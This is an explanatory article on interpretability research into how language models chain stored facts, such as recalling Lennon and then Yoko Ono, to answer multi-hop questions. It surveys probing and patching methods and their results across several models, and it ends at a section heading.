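# How language models answer multi-hop questions by recalling one fact after another

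## What would it mean for a model to recall facts one after another, and how could one tell?

Answering a multi-hop question requires chaining two or more facts together. Researchers use such questions to test whether language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, can combine the facts they have learned as well as repeat them. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The right continuation is "Yoko Ono", because John Lennon performed the song and she was his spouse. Lennon's name does not appear in the sentence.

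Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The example uses two triples, (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono), each of which is a single fact. A hop is one lookup, from an entity and a relation to another entity. Imagine, the entity named in the question, is the head entity, and Yoko Ono is the answer entity. Lennon is the bridge entity because he is the object of the first triple and the subject of the second. Combining the two triples gives the composed fact that the spouse of the performer of Imagine is Yoko Ono.

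In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) treat each relation as a function and write a two-hop question as $r_2(r_1(e_1))$, where $e_1$ is the head entity and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two relations. This works only if each relation has one object, or one that is much better known than the others, so they restrict their questions to such relations.

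The facts have to come from the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. A prompt that states both facts and then asks the question tests reading instead. The interesting case is when the model answers "Yoko Ono" without writing anything first. Latent reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that never appear as text; *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls it implicit reasoning. A model that writes out its steps before answering produces a chain of thought.

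### What happens between the question and the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that many of the early experiments used, the vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. Each layer adds two things to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*,

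$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector, or hidden state, at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from the attention sublayer, which gathers information from the same and earlier positions. The term $m$ comes from the MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, and obtains a score for every token in its vocabulary. That is one forward pass, and it yields one token.

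The layers run once, in order, so if the model needs "John Lennon" to look up his spouse, it must do the second lookup in a later layer than the first. Attention at each token can only use information from that token and earlier ones, which makes "Imagine" the first place where the model has the whole phrase "the performer of Imagine". The model must produce the answer at the final "is", and anything it works out at "Imagine" has to reach "is" through attention, because nothing else connects two positions.

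Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP sublayers in the middle layers recall facts at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports the same roles for MLP sublayers and attention at the subject position in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Geva, Bastings and colleagues describe a single hop in more detail in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Early MLP sublayers add many of the subject's attributes to the representation at its last token. Information about the relation reaches the final position, and attention then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's representation. Attention did this extraction in about 70% of the predictions they examined, often using links between subjects and attributes stored in its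 own parameters. So MLP sublayers are the main site of recall but probably not the only one.

### Three routes to "Yoko Ono"

The model might have stored a direct link from the question to the answer. Training texts about "Imagine" may well mention Yoko Ono, so a model could associate the song with the spouse without using Lennon. This is the simplest kind of shortcut, where a shortcut is any route to the right answer that does not use the bridge entity. If the model answers this way, its hidden states need not represent Lennon at all, and if they do, replacing him with another singer should not change the answer. A model that relies on a direct link should usually fail on questions whose composed fact it never saw in training. It may still succeed on some, because a direct link can be broader than one memorized pair. For example, song titles might hint at their decade strongly enough for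 the model to make a fair guess at the performer's year of birth.

Suppose a model is asked for the spouse of the singer of "Imagine". If it recalls facts serially, it retrieves Lennon and then uses that result to retrieve Ono, within one forward pass. Lennon should become available in some layer, at or after the token "Imagine", and Ono in a later layer. Replacing the model's internal representation of Lennon with that of another singer should make it answer with that singer's spouse. The model should also answer questions it has never seen, provided that it knows both single facts and, importantly, that the second fact is available in the layers where the second lookup happens.

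The model can also write out the intermediate fact, "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", before it answers. Lennon is then part of the input, so the second lookup can start from the first layer, and each pass has only one hop to do. Pan and colleagues describe the written steps as a form of external memory that extends computation beyond the model's fixed depth. Combinations of facts that the model didn't see in training should cause little trouble as long as it knows each fact. Researchers have not settled whether a written chain faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

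The routes also differ in how much a model must store, because composed facts can far outnumber the single facts behind them. A model can use more than one route at once. Yang and colleagues expect a model to combine several pathways for the same prompt, from shallow matching of words that tend to occur together to real multi-hop reasoning, and they look for signs of serial recall even where it does not decide the output.

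Biran and colleagues screen for shortcuts by removing parts of the question. They ask the model to complete "The spouse of the performer is", to test whether it simply names a popular entity, and "The spouse of Imagine is", to test whether the song alone is enough. If the model answers "Yoko Ono" to either fragment, they discard the question for that model. This removed roughly 10% to 14% of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The screen can't detect a memorized answer to the complete question, because a model that had one would still fail on both fragments and the question would be kept.

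Testing a model on questions it has not seen would be cleaner, but hardly anyone can tell which questions those are when the model was trained on a large part of the internet. This is one reason researchers also train small models on invented facts, including models that start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data (grokking).

### The compositionality gap

Before anyone had looked inside the models for a bridge entity, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The models regularly answered both parts of a question correctly but got the two-hop question wrong. The compositionality gap is the fraction of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those whose hops it answers correctly when asked separately.

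*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that the gap persists across four tasks, which include going from a book to its author's birth year and from a park to the capital of its country. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between the 70-billion model and the largest. Letting a model write before it answers helped, but by varying amounts. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, against 41% for its non-reasoning counterpart. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, though other differences between those two systems may well affect the comparison. The absolute numbers should not be taken too literally, because the prompts show ten pairs of input and output without stating the relation, so a model also has to work out what the task is.

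Small recent models show the same thing with ordinary questions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on 20 handwritten two-hop chains. The models answered 19 or 20 of the 20 questions correctly for each single hop, but only 12, 12 and 11 of the composed questions in the first phrasing. The sample is tiny, and a second phrasing raised one model's score from 12 to 14. When the models get a composed question wrong, they typically give the bridge instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

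*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tests questions such as the birthday of somebody's friend, where the bridge is always one person out of 100,000. In most of the settings tried, the model rarely combined the two facts for held-out individuals, even when it named the friend correctly and gave that friend's birthday correctly when asked directly.

A model would have no gap if it always recalled facts serially and could use every fact for either hop. If it had only direct associations, the gap would be large, and it would answer correctly only when it had learned the composed fact itself. Real models fall in between. Scores alone can't show whether a model reached a right answer by recalling the bridge entity or by direct association, so one has to look at its hidden states.

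### Four ways of looking inside

The oldest of the common tools is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The model turns its last hidden state into token scores by means of the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same step early:

$$p_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_i^{(l)})\right)$$

Researchers run the model on the prompt, save the hidden state at some layer and position, apply the model's own final normalization and unembedding to it, and look at the most probable tokens. If "John" ranks high at the token "Imagine" in layer 20, this counts as a sign that the hidden state represents Lennon. The method works because each layer only adds to the hidden state, so its coordinates tend to keep much the same meaning from layer to layer.

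Yang and colleagues used the lens to measure how strongly a model recalls the bridge entity. Their entity recall score is the log probability that the lens assigns to the first token of the entity's name, at the end of the phrase that describes it. Many names start with the same token, such as "John", so a high score doesn't by itself show that the model recalled the right person. The researchers therefore compare the score on a prompt that describes the bridge entity with the score on a near copy that describes somebody else.

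The lens can also miss things. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeats the word "plasma" from earlier in a sentence, but at the position that predicts the word, the lens ranks "plasma" low until the very last layers. The model had kept the word somewhere in a form the lens did not show at that point. The lens's readings in early layers are also often nonsense.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that uses the model itself to put a hidden state into words. To apply it to the song, Biran and colleagues run the two-hop question and save the hidden state at "Imagine" from one layer. They then run the model on an unrelated prompt, a short list of names with descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) that ends in a bare "x". At a chosen layer of this second run, they replace the hidden state of "x" with the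 saved one and let the model continue the text. If it writes about John Lennon, they count Lennon as encoded in the saved state.

The output is much more informative than a ranked list of tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues examined how the first layers of Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, process the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model described a country in the United Kingdom from layers 1 and 2, a royal title from layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself from layer 6.

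Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the second run's own layers may add information that the saved state lacked. For example, if the state held only something like "whoever performed Imagine", the second run might resolve it to Lennon. Patchscopes does guarantee that nothing more comes in from the original question, since the second prompt doesn't contain it. Their criterion is also generous, because they try every layer of the second run, draw three texts for each, and accept a single mention of the bridge.

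Both tools only read. The other two interfere with the computation and watch the answer. Causal tracing, from Meng and colleagues, is a form of patching, which means replacing an internal activation with one from another run, layer or position. It takes three runs. In the clean run the model completes a factual prompt and the experimenter records every hidden state. In the corrupted run random noise on the subject's tokens spoils the answer. The last run has the same noise, but the experimenter puts one clean hidden state back at one position and layer. If the right answer recovers, that state carried something the answer depended on. With $P$ for the probability of the right answer,

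$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues also tried restoring only the MLP or only the attention contribution at that token. The MLP contribution recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention contribution 1.6, and this difference is much of their evidence that MLP sublayers recall facts.

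Attention knockout tests where information travels in a model. Geva and colleagues set the attention from one position to another to zero in a few neighbouring layers and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. For single facts, blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention from the last position to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect appearing in earlier layers.

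In the Lennon question, the obvious place to cut is between "Imagine" and "is". If the answer changes, it depended on information passing between those tokens at those layers. That information could be Lennon's identity, but it could also be the song's, used to look up the answer directly at the last position, or "Yoko Ono", if the model had already found her at the earlier token.

### Decodable is not the same as used

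If Patchscopes finds John Lennon at the token "Imagine" and the model then answers "Yoko Ono", the model could still have associated the song with Ono directly, without using Lennon. Geva and colleagues found that a subject's last token routinely encodes many of the subject's attributes. At "Iron Man", the tokens decoded from GPT-2 included Marvel, Ultron, Tony and Stark. In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens at such a position were words connected with the subject. Lennon may therefore be decodable at "Imagine" in nearly any sentence about the song, including one that asks for its year of release.

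*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, clearly demonstrates the difference. It uses the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates from a thousand sample texts how a small change to a hidden state would, on average, alter the tokens that follow. This gives each token a direction in the space of hidden states. The experimenter can then swap the amounts of two tokens' directions in a hidden state and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

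The model was given a passage in Spanish and several tasks. The word "Spanish" could be decoded about equally well in all of them. Replacing the decoded word with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language, and changed García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it had to name an author who wrote in that language. After the same replacement, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. It did not depend on the word for those two tasks, even though the word was just as decodable there. The comparison covers only eight passages, though the contrast in them is sharp.

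The same swap can test for serial recall. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" can be read from its middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those layers changes the answer to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps made the answer that matched the new bridge the model's top answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "ant" may already contain a little of "6", in which case the swap would supply the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, and found that swapping bridges took effect about 17% earlier in the network. Where a bridge swap failed, the model may have taken a shortcut, or the direction may have captured only part of how the model represents the bridge.

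Failing to find a bridge is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't use one. A tool that looks for single tokens, or for one kind of encoding, can miss a bridge that the model does use, much as the logit lens missed "plasma". Khandelwal and Pavlick, who rely mainly on the logit lens, caution that their methods decode only some of the relevant structure and that a decoded signal does not guarantee causal use, so they add interventions.

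Yang and colleagues test recall and use separately. They first check whether describing the bridge raises its entity recall score. They then check whether raising that score inside the model brings its answer to the two-hop question closer to the answer it gives when the bridge is named, as in "The spouse of John Lennon is". They count a prompt as evidence of latent multi-hop reasoning only if both happen. Each check can come out positive by chance half the time, so about a quarter of prompts would pass even if the model never used a bridge.

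## Do pretrained models find the intermediate entity before the answer?

Yang and colleagues ran their two checks on TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 prompt pairs they built from the Wikidata database. Each pair has a two-hop prompt, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The set covers 52 kinds of composition, including the mother of a song's singer and the founder of a person's university. They tested Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

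### Recalling the bridge and using it

In symbols, the entity recall score, which comes from the logit lens, is for bridge entity $e_2$ at layer $l$

$$\mathrm{EntRec}^{(l)}(e_2) = \log\, \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_i^{(l)})\right)_{t(e_2)}$$

where $i$ is the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge ("the singer of 'Superstition'") and $t(e_2)$ is the first token of the bridge's name. To find out whether the phrase raises the score, Yang and colleagues changed it in two ways. They replaced the song, which gives "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, which gives "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model looks up the singer, the score for Stevie Wonder should be higher with the original phrase than with either replacement. A model that ignored the phrase would pass about half the time.

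When the song was replaced, the 7-billion-parameter model passed on 71% of prompts at its best layer, the 13-billion model on 72% and the 70-billion model on 78%. When the relation was replaced, the figures were 63%, 64% and 76%. The relation test is better at ruling out simple association, because "Superstition" appears in both versions. A model that only connected the song with Stevie Wonder would probably score them about the same. The largest model's lead over the smaller ones was also greater on this test.

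The 71% calls for caution because the 7-billion-parameter model reached it in layer 31, its last layer (the count starts at zero). The score there is just the probability that the model gives to "Stevie" as the next word, and no later layer is left where attention could pass the name on. The effect grew with depth, so it also appeared in layers shortly before the end, but a name recalled that late can do little for a second lookup. With the relation replaced, the effect in the same model peaked in layer 20, which leaves more layers for the second lookup.

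For the second hop, Yang and colleagues measured how similar the model's predictions are for the two prompts in a pair. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities over next tokens for the one-hop and the two-hop prompt, the consistency score is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2), \qquad H(q, p) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

The score rises as the two sets of predictions come closer together. The researchers then changed the hidden state at one layer by a tiny amount, in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

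$$\hat{h}(\alpha) = h + \alpha \, \nabla_h \mathrm{EntRec}(h)$$

A prompt passes if the consistency score has a positive derivative with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 0$. Neither answer has to be right, so a model that has stored something false about Wonder's mother can still pass. This is sensible if the aim is to test whether the model uses what it has stored.

The consistency score rose on 64% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model, 65% in the 13-billion model and 61% in the 70-billion model, again at the best layer. For a model with random weights, the figure was 50%. Larger LLaMA 2 models were therefore better at recalling the bridge but no better at using it. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why the compositionality gap did not narrow in larger GPT-3 models. The gap did narrow with size in Llama 3, so the explanation may not apply to every model family.

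The 7-billion-parameter model passed both checks on 46% of prompts when the song was replaced and on 38% when the relation was replaced, compared with 25% expected by chance. However, two unrelated checks with pass rates of 71% and 64% would both pass on about 45% of prompts. The comparison is rough because the peaks lie in different layers, but it means that recall is hardly more likely to help on prompts where the model recalls the bridge than on other prompts. The joint figure therefore adds little to the two separate ones.

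Results varied widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. On prompts such as "The national anthem of the country led by president Lazarus Chakwera is named", both checks were positive in 66% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the replacement. At most 12 of the 52 kinds passed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence. According to the abstract, the model uses the pathway on more than 80% of prompts of these kinds, but the threshold for both checks together was 64% (0.8 squared).

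Yang and colleagues think their figures are probably a lower bound. They changed one layer at a time and looked at one position, so their method would underestimate recall in a model that spreads it over several layers or tokens.

### From "Imagine" to "is"

Biran and colleagues asked where in the network each entity first appears. They studied six models: LLaMA 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), LLaMA 3 (8 and 70 billion), and Pythia (6.9 and 12 billion). They drew two samples per model from the questions that passed their screen for shortcuts. In one, the model answered both the two-hop question and its first hop correctly. In the other, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the two-hop question wrong. The samples are much smaller than the full set of questions, with 172 to 656 correct cases and 202 to 595 failures per model.

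They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the first-hop phrase ("Imagine" in the Lennon question) and at the last token of the prompt ("is"). The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first produced the entity in the correct cases, and the share of cases in which it produced the entity at all.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
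| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In LLaMA 2 13B, Lennon becomes decodable at "Imagine" in layer 7.7 on average and Ono at "is" in layer 16.9. The order is the same in all six models. Biran and colleagues conclude that the lower layers resolve the first hop at the end of its phrase, the middle layers move the result to the last token, and the upper layers resolve the second hop there. They note that other researchers found a similar circuit at about the same time in a small transformer trained to the point of grokking.

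This early-layer result seems to conflict with that of Yang and colleagues, who found the strongest sign of the bridge at the same kind of token in the last layer of LLaMA 2 7B. The difference comes largely from the tools. When Biran and colleagues mapped which layers of LLaMA 2 13B gave successful readings at "Imagine", they found one cluster in the early layers and another in the late layers. The late-layer readings succeeded almost only when they inserted the state after the final layer of the second run, which is nearly the same as applying the logit lens. So the model encodes the bridge early, in a form that the logit lens mostly fails to decode.

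Biran and colleagues combined three tests to find when information moves from "Imagine" to "is". They blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers and checked whether the model lost the right answer. They projected what each sublayer added at "is" onto the vocabulary and checked whether the bridge was the top token. They also used Patchscopes to look for the bridge at "is". At least one test was positive in 78% to 97% of correct cases. In every model, the earliest positive result came, on average, at a layer between the one where the bridge appeared at "Imagine" and the one where the answer appeared at "is". This order is consistent with a transfer of information between the two hops, although blocking attention cannot show that the information was Lennon's identity.

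At the token "is", the predicted word was more often the top token in an MLP sublayer's contribution than in an attention sublayer's. In LLaMA 2 13B, this happened in 69% of correct cases for MLP sublayers and 29% for attention. In LLaMA 3 8B, it happened in only 18% and 10%, so for most questions neither kind of sublayer had the word as its top token. These contributions came in the upper layers, well after the layers where Patchscopes could first decode the answer.

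The averages in the table do not show which entity came first in each question. For LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at "Imagine" in half of the correct cases and the answer at "is" in 71%, so the two averages cover partly different questions. In the other half of the correct cases, Patchscopes never found the bridge entity at "Imagine". The model may have used a shortcut in some of these cases and Patchscopes may have missed the entity in others, but the data do not separate the two.

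### The order at the last token

If Lennon's identity moved to "is" and the model looked up his spouse there, the bridge should become decodable at "is" before the answer does. This happens in LLaMA 2 7B and the two Pythia models. In LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models, the answer becomes decodable first, at layer 13.5 versus 14.3 for the bridge in LLaMA 3 8B, and at layer 30.7 versus 35.2 in the 70-billion model. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the answer comes first at the last token of LLaMA 3 8B on a different set of two-hop questions, though the bridge was still decodable earlier at the head entity. The paper reports larger reversals for longer chains.

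The gap of 0.8 layers in LLaMA 3 8B is probably too small to mean much by itself, since the bridge figure rests on 37% of cases and the answer figure on 74%. The gap of 4.5 layers in the 70-billion-parameter model is harder to dismiss. It may arise because the model doesn't need to copy Lennon's identity to "is". Geva and colleagues found that attention often extracts an attribute directly from the representation of a subject. If the state at "Imagine" already represents Lennon along with much of what the model knows about him, attention at "is" could extract his spouse, Ono, directly from that state. The model would still have found the bridge before the answer, but the second lookup would happen during the transfer between the tokens rather than after it.

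Patchscopes may also distort the order, because its second run can add information. If the state at "is" held something like "Lennon, spouse", the second run might turn it into "Yoko Ono", and the answer would seem to appear earlier than it did.

A less favourable reading is that the model could have found Ono at "Imagine", through Lennon or a direct link from the song, and copied that answer to the last token. Biran and colleagues looked for the answer only at "is", so their data can't rule this out. The safest claim is that the bridge is usually decodable at "Imagine" before the answer is at "is". Their stronger claim, that the last token receives the bridge and then resolves the second hop, has support from three of the six models and needs one of these other explanations in the other three.

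### Putting a late state back into an early layer

Patchscopes also found the bridge at "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of the failed cases. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model had resolved it too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the fact needed for the second hop. The timing evidence is mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and layer 8.9 in correct cases, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

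They also report that in five of the six models, information tended to leave "Imagine" earlier when the model failed. However, blocking attention counted as affecting a correct answer only if the model lost that answer, while any change in the generated text counted for a wrong one. The looser test for wrong answers will tend to find its first effect in an earlier layer.

Back-patching is their more direct test. They run the question through the model once and save the hidden state at one position and layer, say at "Imagine" after layer 15. Then they run the question again, replace the state at "Imagine" with the saved one at an earlier layer, say layer 5, and let the model finish. The layers between 5 and 15 now process "Imagine" a second time, starting from a state in which the model may already have identified Lennon. The procedure adds no parameters, requires no training, and doesn't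 involve telling the model who the bridge is.

For each question, they repeated this with different pairs of source and target layers, patching "Imagine" and "is" separately. They counted a failed question as fixed if at least one pair produced the right answer. Back-patching at "Imagine" fixed between 32% of failures (LLaMA 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B), and back-patching at "is" fixed between 36% and 62%. Patching "is" fixed more failures in the four LLaMA models, while patching "Imagine" fixed more in the two Pythia models.

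A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the source lies above the target, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. The experimenter can identify the pair that worked only by checking against the known answer, so the 66% measures what the model could do with ideal help, not the accuracy of a method that anyone could use on a question with an unknown answer. With so many attempts, some successes could also be luck, especially where few answers are plausible. Biran and colleagues report that correct cases stayed correct 100% of the time, but this means only that at least one pair preserved the answer in each case. They say that back-patching isn't a practical method and that chain of thought would do far better if accuracy were the only goal.

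Which layers worked is more informative than the totals. In LLaMA 2 13B, patching "Imagine" worked best with states from the lower layers, where the model normally resolves the first hop, and never worked when the target was a high layer. Patching "is" worked best when a state from the upper layers went into a low one. Both results are consistent with the model running out of suitable layers, but they don't show whether it needed a fact held only in the lower layers or just more steps of computation, because going through the same layers twice supplies both. Pan and colleagues describe a later method, back-attention, that changes the model itself so that lower layers can reuse information that higher layers computed at other positions. It substantially improved multi-hop accuracy.

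### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Back-patching gives a state more layers to pass through, but it doesn't change which bridge the state represents. Serial recall predicts, more specifically, that a different bridge should lead to a different answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The bridge entity, Texas, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

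Their main tool is the attribution graph. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what an active neuron represents, so the researchers trained a replacement for the MLP sublayers. It has 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to a single recognizable concept, such as Texas. The researchers ran the prompt through this replacement model and calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output. The features are the nodes of the graph and the contributions are its edges. They then removed nodes and edges that had little influence on the answer and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

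The replacement does not exactly reproduce Claude's activations on a given prompt, so the researchers make up the difference with error terms that they cannot interpret. They also copy Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. The graph can therefore show that features at "Dallas" contribute to features at a later token, but not why attention connected the two tokens.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate other features that promote the names of capitals in general. These and the Texas features together promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. They conclude that the model does real two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut on this prompt.

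These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested Claude itself by pushing each group of features below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the features for Texas and for saying "Austin", but left those for naming a capital mostly unchanged. Claude then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made Claude give an answer that was not a capital. These results are consistent with two steps, but suppressing Dallas cannot distinguish between the two routes, because both start from the Dallas features.

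Replacing the model's representation of Texas can test whether it uses the state to find the capital. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas" and the direct route to Austin was still available, so the later part of the computation must be able to take a state as input and return its capital. Replacing Texas with other places gave similar results. When the replacement was not a US state, the researchers sometimes had to activate its features more strongly, perhaps because the later computation normally takes a state as input.

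The swap shows less about how much each route contributes to the answer on an ordinary run. The experimenters chose how strongly to activate California and suppress Texas, and a strong enough signal can override a shortcut that would otherwise have contributed substantially.

Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common they are. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases that worked. An intervention on features can also confirm the graph almost automatically, since their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. They consider the change in the model's output the most important check, and the switch to "Sacramento" is such a change.

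### Replications on newer models

A learned set of features might make the Texas step look more distinct than it is in the model's actual computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own MLP neurons. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the output. The estimate came from a simplified backward pass that treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear. Small sets of neurons carried particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's output.

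Their evidence that a computation can be described accurately in terms of neurons comes mainly from a grammar task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. When the researchers set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model behaved almost exactly as before on this task. Their replication of the multi-hop result makes it much less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of Anthropic's learned features or a peculiarity of one Claude model. But it uses the same family of questions about cities, states and capitals, so it provides little evidence about questions involving singers and spouses.

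*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* covers a wider range of questions and newer Claude models. After swapping bridges such as "spider" and "ant", the researchers used 90 prompts to find which part of a hidden state produces the swap's effect. They averaged the model's hidden states over prompts that use different clues to imply the same bridge, such as China, and contain different questions about it. They subtracted the average over all bridges to get a direction for China without using the Jacobian lens. They then split this direction into a part that 25 of the lens's token directions could reproduce and a remainder.

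The part that matched the lens made up only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping that part alone between two bridges changed the answer to match the new bridge on 61% of prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the lens part at its original value. So in these models the second lookup seems to depend mostly on the small part of the state tied to words the model could output. The bridge found by tools that read out words is therefore mostly the one the model uses.

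Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In a related test, the researchers swapped entities named in the prompt, for example France for China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed mainly where the original concept had registered only weakly in the lens, which was common for numbers and rare for countries. Some of the failed bridge swaps may be similar cases, so they should not all be counted as shortcuts.

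The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a band of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on 50 two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and grammar judgements hardly changed. But accuracy also fell sharply on trivia questions, many of which need only one fact. Two-hop answers therefore depend on this part of the state, but the experiment doesn't show that chaining itself does. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell considerably less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

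The clearest evidence on order comes from arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires the intermediate values 21 and 42. At the last token, all three numbers began to rise in the lens's ranking about a third of the way through the network. The value 21 reached the top first, at about 71% of the network's depth, followed by 42 at about 79% and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the computation depended on the values at those depths.

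A record of when each number first became detectable would have shown almost no order here, even though the model clearly computed the values in sequence. The averages for Lennon and Ono at "is" are records of that kind, which is another reason not to read too much into a difference of a layer or two. The same researchers also found that the tuned lens, a variant trained to match the model's final output, tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate step. A model may also need different layers to multiply 21 by 2 than to recall a stored fact about John Lennon.

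## What do models trained to grokking do with a two-hop question?

A small transformer trained from scratch on invented facts allows a cleaner test than a pretrained model. Researchers know every individual fact and every composed fact in its training data, so they can test it on questions they know it hasn't seen. If they also draw the facts at random, the questions contain no hints, and a right answer means that the model combined two facts, barring a lucky guess.

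Such models tend to fit their training data quickly but answer unseen questions badly at first. They improve only if training continues long after they fit the training data, and this delayed generalization is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named it in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol, and tested it on the other half.

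The model got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the parameters on a batch of examples. It needed close to a million steps to do as well on the unseen equations, and showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000. Power and colleagues deliberately made this case extreme to show how late generalization can begin, by leaving out weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that speeds up generalization. With more training data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose more closely together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also induced grokking outside arithmetic, on tasks with images, language and molecules.

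### A world of 40,000 facts

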